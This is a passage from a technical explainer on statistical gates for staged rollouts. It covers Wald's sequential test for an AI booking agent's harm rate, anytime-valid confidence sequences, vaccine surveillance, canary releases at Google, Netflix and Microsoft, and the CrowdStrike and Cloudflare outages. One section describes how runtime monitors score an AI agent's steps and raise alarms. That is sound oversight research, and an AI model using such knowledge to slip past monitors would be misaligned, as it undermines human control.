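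Setting the ratio equal to 19 and taking logarithms gives

n = (2.944 + 2.303x)/0.000009.

With no harms, the agent passes after about 327,000 tasks, and each harm adds about 256,000. For the lower boundary, the 2.944 changes sides:

n = (2.303x − 2.944)/0.000009.

With one harm this is negative, so a single harm can never halt the agent, however early it comes.

| Serious harms so far | Halt if they occur within | Expand after |
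|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 327,000 tasks |
| 1 | – | 583,000 tasks |
| 2 | 185,000 tasks | 839,000 tasks |
| 3 | 440,000 tasks | 1,095,000 tasks |

Wald's boundaries are slightly approximate because a harm makes the ratio jump past the lower boundary instead of landing on it. In this example, an agent with the unacceptable harm rate passes 5.1% of the time, and the test halts a good agent only about 2% of the time.

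The good agent needs about 415,000 tasks on average. A gate fixed in advance would have to allow two harms in 630,000 tasks to give it a similar chance of passing, so the sequential test uses about a third fewer tasks. For an agent at the unacceptable rate, the test ends after about 250,000 tasks on average. It takes longest for agents in between, averaging roughly 550,000 tasks when the rate is about 0.4 per 100,000. The test has no fixed end, but the company can set a cap and count an unfinished test as a failure, which cannot make a dangerous agent more likely to pass.

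Under the sequential test, an agent with a perfect record needs 327,000 tasks instead of 300,000. Betschinske and colleagues likewise see the main advantage as being able to continue after a failure without starting again. An agent whose harm rate is half the limit passes about 38% of the time, about as often as under the two-harm gate.

#### Choosing the two rates

The guarantee depends on where the good and bad failure rates lie relative to the limit. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems that set the good rate at the limit and the bad rate above it. This tests whether a system's failure rate is closer to the limit or to the higher rate, so it can pass many systems that exceed the limit.

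Suppose the company tested the booking agent using one harm per 100,000 tasks as the good rate and one per 10,000 as the bad rate. An agent with no recorded harms would pass after only 33,000 tasks, but an agent with a harm rate twice the company's limit would pass 89% of the time. To control the risk of expanding an unacceptable agent, the company must set the bad rate no higher than its limit and the good rate below the bad rate.

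### A few planned looks

Testing after every task is practical for a company whose computers record every booking, but not when a committee has to meet, review cases and agree on which ones count. Group-sequential designs allow a few looks at the data, planned in advance, and cap the overall chance of a false positive across them. Pocock's version uses the same significance level at every look, stricter than a single test would need.

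Pocock applied the method to a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, as if the organisers had planned five looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. In a single test, this difference would be significant at a level of about 4%, but with five looks the required level is 1.58%. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

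Because stricter levels make it harder to declare a difference, a trial with five looks must be prepared to enrol about 21% more patients than a trial with one to have the same 90% power, according to Pocock's calculations. But if the expected difference is real, the five-look trial usually stops early and needs 31% fewer patients on average. Two looks provide most of that reduction and raise the maximum enrolment by 10%. Pocock found little benefit in more than five.

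The travel company could divide its 5% equally between two looks. At 369,000 tasks, the agent passes if it has caused no serious harm. Otherwise it continues to 500,000 tasks and passes if it has caused only one in total. An agent at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing at each look. One that is ten times safer passes 91% of the time, usually at the earlier look. A single gate that allows one harm takes 474,000 tasks, so using two looks can finish 105,000 tasks sooner and takes at most 26,000 more.

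Planning looks at the data in advance constrains a company. If it schedules two looks and then adds a third because the second was disappointing, it inflates the error rate again. Of the 38 trial organisers who answered Pocock's question about stopping rules, 22 had none, although most reviewed their results as they went along.

### Methods that allow a look at any time

Statisticians call a method anytime-valid if its guarantee holds whenever the user decides to stop, even if the data prompted the decision. Many of these methods use e-values, which are measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 if the claim under test is true. The travel company is testing the claim that the agent's rate is at or above the limit.

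The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-value, which behaves like money in a fair bet. The company stakes $1 against the claim. Its money grows about 2.5-fold with every 100,000 clean tasks and falls by 90% with every harm. If the agent is exactly at the limit, the average stays at $1. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks the data. With no harms, the company reaches $20 after 333,000 tasks. The 1-in-20 bound still holds if the company drops the lower boundary, pauses the test for a month, or continues past the planned end.

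This particular bet pays best if the agent really is about ten times safer than the limit. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, avoid choosing one good rate by averaging over many. They had in mind crash reports and customer calls after a software change, the kind of data that Netflix watches in its canary tests. Their method gives a confidence sequence, a running series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them, at any time, misses the true value. With their tuning parameter set to 1, the upper bound on the expected number of harms after x harms is the larger solution L of

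x! · e^L / (1 + L)^(x+1) = 20.

With no harms, L is 4.74, compared with 3.00 for a single look. (It equals the single-look constant for one harm because the two equations happen to be the same.) The company would need 474,000 clean tasks, 58% more than the rule of three requires. The interval uses part of the 5% for its lower end, so a version with only an upper bound would need somewhat fewer tasks.

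| Method | Tasks needed with no harms | With one harm | With two harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate, chosen in advance | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| Two planned looks | 369,000 | 500,000 | Fails |
| Wald's test | 327,000 | 583,000 | 839,000 |
| Lindon and Kallus's confidence sequence | 474,000 | 721,000 | 930,000 |

With the method in the top row, the company has to pick one column before it starts. The methods in the other rows let it move to columns further right as harms occur.

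Wald's test looks like the best choice for the travel company if it has good reason to expect an agent about ten times safer than the limit. The confidence sequence is worth the extra exposure it needs when nobody can say in advance how good the agent is, or when the company wants a bound it can publish every week. Lindon and Kallus's version also allows the rate to vary over time, for example around holidays, but it then bounds the average rate so far, not next month's rate.

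### Sequential tests of AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when a developer can stop testing and deploy. The rule puts an anytime-valid upper bound on the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Known kinds of failure do not count, because the paper assumes the developer can fix them or plan for them.

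They tested the rule on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI model had sorted the failures in these sessions into 538 kinds. They drew sessions at random from this collection so that they could compare the bound with the true probability. The bound held throughout in 97% of runs. Showing that the probability of a new kind of failure was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, each with a reliable label.

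Reliable labels are expensive if people have to provide them. When Li and colleagues used a cheaper, imperfect labeller and checked only a sample of its labels, the number of reliable labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. A travel company with many bookings and few reviewers might welcome that trade-off.

A 10% chance of a new kind of failure is very far from one serious harm per 100,000 tasks. The rule also gives a new way of misspelling a name the same weight as a new way of stranding a customer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the severity of failures, so it is better suited to deciding when ordinary testing is no longer informative than to limiting rare, severe harms.

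Testers often don't sample at random. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) concerns audits in which each result can influence the choice of the next test, and notes that e-values control false alarms under any sampling scheme. But a tester who looks for weak spots will find failures more often than customers do. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each failure by how common its task is in deployment relative to the test, which requires the tester to know both frequencies.

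The same mathematics can also be used to monitor a single task as it runs. In *E-valuator* (2025), a checking model scores an agent's progress after every step, and the method calculates the ratio of how likely those scores are in a failed run to how likely they are in a successful one. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), raising an alarm when this ratio reaches 20 would limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. If the alarm went off while the booking agent was making a cancellation, the cancellation could be passed to a person before it took effect. This would reduce the number of harms, but the company could not use the alarm to measure how many remain.

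### Weekly checks on new vaccines

The United States has used sequential tests to monitor new vaccines since the mid-2000s. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project, combines the records of several health plans. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes its early use in monitoring a meningitis vaccine for adolescents, with data from eight plans updated and analysed weekly.

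The project uses a variant of Wald's test that Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. Wald's test needs a specific bad rate, but nobody knows beforehand how much a vaccine might raise the risk of, say, seizures. The variant uses whichever raised rate fits the record best. If analysts expect μ cases without any effect of the vaccine and observe a larger number x, the ratio is

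(x/μ)^x · e^(μ − x).

Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, so the analysts have to raise the threshold. The threshold also depends on how long they plan to keep monitoring.

With a threshold of 33, eight cases where 2.6 were expected would raise an alarm, and so would a single case where only 0.01 had been expected. An alarm over one patient is rarely useful, so some analysts require at least two or three cases. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, found that such a minimum can make the test more likely to detect a real problem, and quicker on average to do so, at the same overall risk of a false alarm. Preventing alarms on the earliest cases leaves more of the allowed false-alarm risk for later ones.

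Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near real-time surveillance systems, most of them American. The maximised test was the most common method: 44% used the Poisson version and 24% used a version for comparing two groups. Only 75% of the studies dealt with confounding (other differences between vaccinated people and the comparison group that could affect the result). Confounding can make the expected number of cases wrong, and no sequential boundary corrects for that error.

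### Why weaker evidence can justify a halt

Analysts monitoring an approved vaccine assume it is safe and look for evidence of harm, whereas a company using an exposure gate assumes the agent may be unacceptable and looks for evidence that it is safe. The travel company needs to do both at once, and it has no reason to require equally strong evidence of harm and of safety.

The company can reverse a mistaken halt after some weeks of investigation, whereas a mistaken expansion exposes ten times as many customers. Halting more readily also leaves the 5% guarantee intact, because a halted agent cannot pass.

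If the company keeps the upper boundary at 19 but halts when the ratio falls to 1/5 instead of 1/19, one harm in the first 77,000 tasks is enough to halt the agent, as are two in the first 333,000. The test then halts more than half of agents at the limit over their first harm, and slightly fewer of them eventually pass than before. But it also halts 11% of agents that are ten times safer than the limit, compared with 2% when the lower boundary is 1/19.

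The company can also halt for reasons outside the test, such as a near miss that reveals a design fault. But it must not reset the count after each halt and treat the next attempt as if it were the only one. If the repairs have no effect, an agent at the limit has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts at a 5% test. Whether a repair that works justifies restarting the count depends on how much evidence the old record still provides about the changed system.

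### Harms that arrive late

All these methods assume that the company knows the outcome of every task it counts. But some harms appear only when the customer travels, so recent tasks look safer than they are. This bias is greatest early on, when recent tasks make up most of the record.

If the agent handles 100,000 tasks a month and every harm comes to light two months after the booking, then when the total reaches 327,000 tasks, only the first 127,000 are old enough for a harm to have come to light. An agent whose harm rate is exactly at the limit then has a 28% chance of showing no harms so far, instead of the 4% that the calculation assumes. Anytime-valid methods don't fix this, because they correct for repeated looks at the data, not for harms that have not yet come to light.

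The simplest remedy is to count a task only once its outcome is known. Pocock similarly recommended waiting a fixed period, perhaps three months, before judging each patient when tumours take weeks to respond. A less wasteful approach is to count each task as a fraction, based on the share of harms that would have surfaced by then. If half of all harms surface within a month, 1,000 month-old tasks without a reported harm count as 500, just as they would if the company never detected half of all harms.

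Waiting for outcomes delays the decision to expand, but the company should count a reported harm towards a halt immediately. A sequential test still cannot respond to a harm before it is reported. An agent causing harm at ten times the limit would harm about 20 more customers in the two months before the company heard about the first harm. In the lymphoma trial, the organisers did not analyse the final response data until more than a year after the last patient had joined.

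## Canary releases in software

Software companies use exposure gates many times a day. In a canary release, a company sends a small share of its traffic to a new version of a program and widens the release only if the new version performs no worse than the old one. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas. A canary release compares two versions running at the same time, whereas the booking agent's gates compare its record with a fixed limit. A canary release can therefore show that an update has made things worse, but not whether either version is good enough.

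### The procedure

The company starts a few servers with the new version, called the canary, and an equal number of fresh servers with the old version, called the baseline or control. The existing servers keep running the old version. Slides from the software conference QCon New York (2015) show how Netflix would divide 100 servers: 88 continue with the old version, six form the control and six form the canary. Monitoring software records the chosen measures, such as response times and the share of requests that fail, separately for each group. If the canary does worse, the company sends its traffic back to the old version and looks for the fault. Otherwise, it sends more traffic to the new version and checks again, until the new version receives all the traffic.

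*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable services, shows why the canary and the rest of the service need separate records. In its example, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests. The error rate for the whole service rises by one percentage point, which engineers could mistake for ordinary variation, but the canary's 20% error rate is obvious. The canary also limits the damage, since 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%.

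Google recommends starting with a small canary, judged by obvious signs of trouble such as crashes and failed requests, followed by a larger one that can supply enough data for subtler measures. It suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, because someone has to set and update the acceptable change for each. The release schedule also limits how long a canary can run. A team that releases 20 updates a day can't watch each one for a week, and if several canaries overlap, it is hard to tell which one caused a problem.

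### Why the old version runs alongside

A canary release runs the old and new versions at the same time, so if both receive the same mix of requests, changes in traffic affect them equally. Replacing the old version everywhere and comparing error rates before and after is less reliable, because error rates vary with the time of day and the day of the week. For example, if 0.1% of requests normally fail at weekends and 0.2% on weekdays, a harmless update released on Monday morning would appear to double the error rate, while an update that did double it would appear to change nothing if released on Friday night.

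Servers already running in production are not a fair comparison for a canary because they have often-used data ready in memory, while a newly started server has to fetch it. Eran Davidovich of the navigation company Waze and Théo Chamley of Google therefore recommend starting the baseline at the same time as the canary, with the same number of servers and the same amount and type of traffic (*Canary analysis*, 2019).

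A concurrent baseline can still mislead when the two versions share equipment. If the canary overloads a database that both use, both slow down and the difference between them disappears. Google recommends checking the service against absolute limits as well.

### How many requests the comparison needs

Let p₁ be the old version's error rate and p₂ the new version's. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

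n = (1.96 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting both apparent increases and apparent decreases, and 0.842 again gives 80% power. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the company needs

7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

requests in each group. The table also gives the time this takes for a service that handles 1,000 requests per second and sends 1% of them to the canary and another 1% to the baseline.

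| Rise in the error rate | Requests in each group | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,100 | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.12% | 431,000 | 12 hours |
| 1 to 2 per million | 23.5 million | 27 days |
| 1 to 1.2 per million | 432 million | 16 months |

When errors are rare, detecting a doubling of the error rate takes about 23.5/p₁ requests in each group, where p₁ is the old version's error rate. By then, the old version will have produced about 24 errors and the new one about 47, however long that takes. A canary can therefore catch a badly broken update within minutes, but it needs most of a month to detect a doubling of a one-in-a-million error rate.

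Using all the remaining traffic as the baseline would reduce the canary requests needed by about a third, to 15,700 in the second row, because the company would know the old error rate almost exactly. But older servers might differ from the canary for reasons unrelated to the update, and more traffic does not remove that bias. A smaller baseline of fresh servers is therefore usually better, even though it requires more canary requests.

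### How Google, Netflix and Microsoft decide

#### Google's Canary Analysis Service

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's internal system of the same name evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system compares measures such as crash rates between the canary and a control group, and passes a change only if every check passes. It usually needs at least five minutes of data.

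Teams can choose their own statistical tests or let the service learn from previous releases. If a particular check has often failed for a program, the service treats that failure as normal and ignores it. This reduces false alarms, but Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if a team keeps retrying a harmful release, the service eventually treats its failures as normal too. Some teams have also overridden a correct failure result and released a broken version.

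Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal investigation. They also report that groups that don't use it have noticeably more of these investigations. Neither claim comes from a controlled comparison, and the groups that adopted the service may already have been more careful. The developers considered ignoring some failures at random to measure the benefit, but expected the severity of outages to vary too much for a clear answer.

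#### Kayenta

Netflix and Google jointly developed Kayenta, a free tool for other companies. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes a setup in which the canary receives perhaps 1% of the traffic and typically runs on three servers beside three fresh baseline servers. Kayenta combines the comparisons between them into a score from 0 to 100. Under thresholds the company sets, the release continues after a high score, a person may decide after a middling one, and the old version is restored after a low one.

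*How canary judgment works*, from the documentation for the release software Spinnaker, explains how its Kayenta component scores a canary. For each measure, the default method uses the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. It flags a difference only if a 98% confidence interval lies outside a band of tolerated differences and the change is large enough. The score is the percentage of measures that pass, weighted by the group each measure belongs to. One failure among 20 equally weighted measures still leaves a score of 95, so a company can mark a measure as critical, and a large enough failure on that measure then sets the whole score to zero.

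A new version can pass because the data were too noisy to reveal a problem. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the new version is 23% slower, over the company's 20% limit, but passes because its response times vary so widely. Kayenta, Spinnaker's canary analysis tool, also counts it as a pass if neither version records any errors. But zero errors in 30,000 requests only rules out error rates above about 1 in 10,000.

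Davidovich and Chamley advise collecting at least 50 data points for each measure. If each point summarises a minute of traffic, the comparison takes at least 50 minutes, and they say a full analysis can last several hours. They also suggest testing the old version against itself, where any failure is a false alarm. Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

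#### Netflix's continuous tests

Kayenta's tests assume that the data are checked only once, but Netflix's developers ran them repeatedly to find problems sooner. This produced false alarms that sent developers looking for faults that did not exist. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) replaced those tests with anytime-valid tests, which allow developers to check the data after every observation.

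These tests compare the whole distribution of a measure. Netflix tracks the delay between a viewer pressing play and the film starting. An update could leave the average delay unchanged but lengthen the longest delays, which matter most to viewers with slow connections. The test raises an alarm once the data show, at 99% confidence in Netflix's examples, that delays have increased in some part of the distribution. It accepts the update once the data show that any worsening is smaller than the developers' chosen tolerance.

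In one release, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. These are two chosen examples, so they show how fast the method can be but not how often it misses a fault.

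Accepting an update takes much longer than rejecting a very bad one. If the developers will tolerate a shift of up to one percentage point in the share of films that take longer than any given time to start, the test might need about 1.5 million plays in each group to accept the update, by Lindon and colleagues' formulas. A test that checked the data only once would need about 480,000. Even with the larger sample, a fault that makes one play in 1,000 extremely slow could pass, because it shifts the distribution by only a tenth of a percentage point. Measures with little data, such as successful starts on a rarely used device, also take longer. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that regression adjustment, which uses other information to account for some of the variation between users, shortens canary tests of this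 kind.

#### Microsoft's Gandalf

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, may have more than 300 updates under way on the same day, so engineers who see a fault have to work out which update caused it. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this. The system uses the previous 30 days, rather than a fresh baseline, to forecast how often each kind of fault should occur, and looks for large departures from the forecast. It counts a fault as evidence against updates that reached the affected machine shortly before it, and in favour of updates that arrived only afterwards. It also checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that have the update. It then uses the number of machines and customers affected to decide whether to stop the update.

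One part of Gandalf looks for problems within an hour of each installation, and a slower part looks for them over a 30-day period. Updates pass through several test environments before they reach production. For software on the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in eight months, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Of the updates it flagged as suspicious, it stopped 99.2% before they reached production. Microsoft reports that no bad update of this kind caused a major outage in that period.

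Gandalf monitored more than 1,200 regional releases of the software that manages the cloud. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. Microsoft reports a recall of 99.8%, but recall normally means the share of real problems that a system catches, and Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real problems, or about 95%. The higher figure is close to the share of all releases in which Gandalf did not miss a problem. That share would be high even for a much worse detector, because most releases are harmless.

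In one case, Gandalf stopped an update because another component had begun to fail. The team responsible decided from past experience that the failures were unrelated to the update and overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again in the next environment, and a closer investigation found that the update had caused the failures.

### Updates that went everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers an update that made them crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. In a preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) described the update as a routine configuration change to its security software, meant to gather data on possible new attack methods.

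The CrowdStrike update used a 21st field of data, but the program on the computer supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing field. Earlier updates of the same kind had worked because they did not require the program to check that field. CrowdStrike relied partly on those successes when it released the new update.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent configuration updates like this one to all customers at once. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, these updates had also not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as program updates. A canary release would almost certainly have caught the fault, because computers crashed soon after receiving the update. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to one computer in 1,000 and waited for the results, about 8,500 would have crashed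 instead of 8.5 million.

But the monitoring would have had to treat missing data as a failure. A crashed computer may send no error reports, and Kayenta can be set to replace missing error counts with zeros. With only that setting, a crashed canary could look like one without errors. Spinnaker recommends also choosing measures that should always have data and marking them as failed if the data are missing.

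CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*). This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed, many of which had to be fixed by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were back online by 29 July, ten days later. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the changes the company made afterwards, including better tests and additional deployment stages with checks for configuration updates. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when they receive these updates.

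Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had two similar outages in late 2025. On 18 November, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect automated traffic, which Cloudflare regenerated every few minutes and sent to its whole network. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software failed. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic. It was applying the database change gradually, but every server received each new file, whether or not the file came from an updated part of the database. The network therefore alternated between good and bad files, and Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack.

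On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to its firewall when engineers found that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They switched off the tool through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off exposed an old bug, and many websites returned errors for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Cloudflare had started making configuration changes safer after the November outage but had not finished. After the December outage, it committed to releasing configuration changes in stages, with health checks and automatic reversal, as it already did for its software.

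CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had staged releases, but not for the changes that caused these outages. To be protected by canary releases, a company has to use them for every kind of change that can stop the service, including changes to settings and data files.

### Faults a canary misses

Canaries work best when a harm is frequent, appears quickly, shows up in the measurements and is reversible. The travel company could use one to check a new version of its booking agent for misspelt names. But detecting a rise in serious harms from one to two per 100,000 tasks would take about 2.35 million tasks on each version. At 10 million tasks a year, that would take almost six months, even if the company split all its traffic equally between the two versions. In that time, the new version would seriously harm about 47 customers, compared with about 24 for the old one.

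Some faults take longer to appear than the canary runs. In one test environment at Azure, computers began to crash between 24 and 72 hours after a networking software update installed a driver that conflicted with older software on some network cards. A check that ended after an hour would have passed the update, but Gandalf's 30-day search caught the fault before the update reached production. A wrong cancellation by the booking agent can go unnoticed for months.

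The agent could also cancel the wrong flight quickly and without any technical error. Measures such as response time and failed requests would count this as a success, so the canary would pass no matter how many customers it harmed. To catch these mistakes, the company would have to compare bookings with what customers requested, at least in a sample.

Restoring the old version cannot reverse a data leak, and Google's calculation of how many requests fail because of a canary explicitly excludes such incidents.

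Other faults appear only under heavy load. On Christmas Eve 2011, people following Santa's journey online sent Google's satellite image service 25 times its normal peak traffic, according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. A canary on an ordinary day would not have tested the service at that load. Google therefore warns against running canaries only at quiet times.

A new version can overload a shared system only after it receives enough traffic. Suppose it makes three database requests where the old version made one. With 5% of traffic on the new version, the load on the shared database rises by only 10%, and both versions respond normally. At 25% the load is one and a half times the original, and at 50% it has doubled. If the database can handle only twice its original load, it fails when the release passes 50%, even though every earlier comparison between the versions may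 have shown no problem. The company can predict this by measuring the total database load at each stage and calculating the load at the next.

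## Setting the size of the next stage from the last

After two clean stages, the travel company has run 110,000 tasks without a serious harm and wants to run 1 million more. The upper bound shows how high the agent's harm rate could still be. To choose the size of the next stage, the company also needs to forecast how likely that stage is to pass without a serious harm. The forecast depends on how many tasks the agent has already run, how many the next stage would add, and what the company had reason to believe about the agent before it handled any bookings.

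### A forecast from the record alone

Suppose the company claims no prior knowledge and treats every harm rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Bayes' theorem then weights each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the probability that it would produce n clean tasks. Averaging the chance of m further clean tasks over the weighted rates gives

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

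where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With 110,000 past tasks and 1 million future ones, the chance of no harm is about 10%. A next stage as long as the whole record has a 50% chance. For a 95% chance, the next stage could be only a nineteenth as long as the record, or about 5,800 tasks.

The company's limit of one serious harm per 100,000 tasks would allow about ten in a stage of 1 million tasks. Under the same prior, the chance of ten or fewer is 68%. For lost trips, this is a more useful forecast than the chance of no harm at all, which matters for a harm the company can't accept even once, such as losing its reservation records.

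A uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it gives a 50% probability to agents that ruin more than half of all bookings. Winkler and colleagues point out that the various priors statisticians use to express ignorance give very different results when the record contains no events. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. With the same evidence, it raises the company's estimated chance of a clean stage from 10% to 31%.

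Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what people already know. In their example of the new contrast agent, they start from the old agent's reaction rate of 0.15% and suppose that the doctors were 95% sure beforehand that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%. They fit a prior distribution to these two judgements. After 167 patients have received the new agent without a serious reaction, this prior gives a 93% chance that none of the next 1,000 will have one, compared with 14% under a uniform prior.

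### Stating only part of the prior

The doctors in this example made two judgements, and the rest of the prior came from the choice of curve. Another curve could fit the same two judgements and give a different forecast. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) doubt that software experts can do much better. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software expert sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

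Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad applied to the monitor in a self-driving car, requires assessors to state only the parts of the prior that they can defend. It then calculates the most pessimistic forecast consistent with those parts.

In the simplest version, the assessor gives a single number, the probability P that the harm is impossible because the system has no fault that could cause it. With probability 1 − P, the system has such a fault, and the assessor says nothing about how often it causes harm. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case puts all of this remaining probability on a single harm rate q. The chance of m more clean tasks after n clean ones is then

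R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

If q is very high, the agent would almost certainly have caused harm already, so the clean record rules it out. If q is very low, the agent will probably cause no harm in the next stage either. The worst value lies between, where a faulty agent could easily have produced the clean record but will probably cause harm in the next stage. To find it, let k be m/n and let v be (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty agent completes the past tasks cleanly. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives

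(k + 1)P·v^k + k(1 − P)·v^(k+1) = P,

and at that point R = (k + 1)v^k.

For the booking agent, k is 9.09. If P is 0.9, v is 0.77 and R is 0.93, so the next million tasks have at least a 93% chance of causing no serious harm. In the worst case, a faulty agent causes an average of one serious harm per 420,000 tasks. Such an agent would have a 77% chance of completing the first two stages without serious harm, but a 91% chance of causing serious harm in the third.

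| Prior confidence that the harm is impossible | Next 110,000 tasks clean | Next 1 million clean | Next 10 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Uniform prior, for comparison | 50% | 10% | 1% |

As the next stage grows, each worst-case forecast falls towards the prior confidence. Before the agent handled any bookings, the company could already have claimed a 90% chance of a clean third stage, and the 110,000 clean tasks raised that by only three percentage points.

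#### Pessimism that backfires

Strigini and Povyakalo show that using a uniform prior for a faulty agent's harm rate leads to very optimistic forecasts. The prior seems cautious because its average harm rate is one in two, but a few clean tasks are enough to rule out agents that bad. With P at 0.9, the chance of any harm in the next million tasks is about one in a million under this prior, compared with about 7% under the worst-case prior.

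Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example of how much unsupported detail in a prior can matter. With a full uniform prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure to support a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They also keep only the probabilities that the same prior assigns to three ranges of the failure rate, and assume the worst within each range. The requirement then rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they draw the boundaries.

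#### When harm is unlikely but possible

Few people could justify being 90% confident that an AI agent cannot make a serious booking mistake. The claim is more believable for a small piece of conventional software, such as a check that blocks any cancellation the customer has not confirmed. For the agent, the company might claim only that the harm rate is probably very low.

If the company is 90% confident that the harm rate is at most one per 10 million tasks, rather than zero, the worst-case chance of a third stage without harm falls from 93% to 84%. If it is 90% confident only that the rate is at most one per million, the chance falls to 34%, because an agent with exactly that rate would probably cause a harm in a million tasks. The company can therefore treat a low harm rate as zero in its prior only when the next stage is so short that an agent with that rate would be very unlikely to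 cause harm.

### The confidence horizon

The same calculation can give the longest stage that meets a required confidence. Bishop and colleagues call this length the confidence horizon and express it as a multiple k of past operation. A k of 5 means the clean record supports five times as much future operation. The table gives the prior confidence P needed for several values of k.

| k | P for a 90% chance of no harm | P for 95% | P for 99% | Horizon in time for a steadily growing fleet |
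|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.05 × time so far |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 2.32 × |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.45 × |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 × |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.41 × |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 × |

If the travel company has 90% prior confidence and wants a 95% chance of no harm, k is 3, so after 110,000 clean tasks it can run 330,000 more, but not the planned million. If those are clean too, the record grows to 440,000 tasks and the company can run another 1.32 million. Bishop and colleagues call this loop confidence bootstrapping. If the harm is impossible with probability 90%, then judged at the start, the chance of ever seeing it is at most 10%, however many stages there are.

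Bishop and colleagues also work through an early test of a self-driving car. The developer has 80% confidence that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres, roughly the human rate for fatal accidents, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each step. The table gives a k of 3, so one car can run for a month, then three for a month, then nine for a month. After those 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. The calculation treats the low accident rate as zero. They accept this for about the first 100 vehicle-months, when that rate adds only about 1% to the risk.

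#### Why growth shortens the horizon

Managers plan by the calendar, so they have to convert a horizon measured in use into weeks or years. The booking agent takes 33 weeks to complete 330,000 tasks at 10,000 tasks a week, but only 3.3 weeks if the company increases traffic tenfold.

If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet grows in proportion to time, and its total use grows with the square of time. Total use reaches k + 1 times its current level when the fleet has run for √(k + 1) times as long, so the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already completed. With a k of 5, one clean year supports about a year and a half more, regardless of how many vehicles the factory makes each month.

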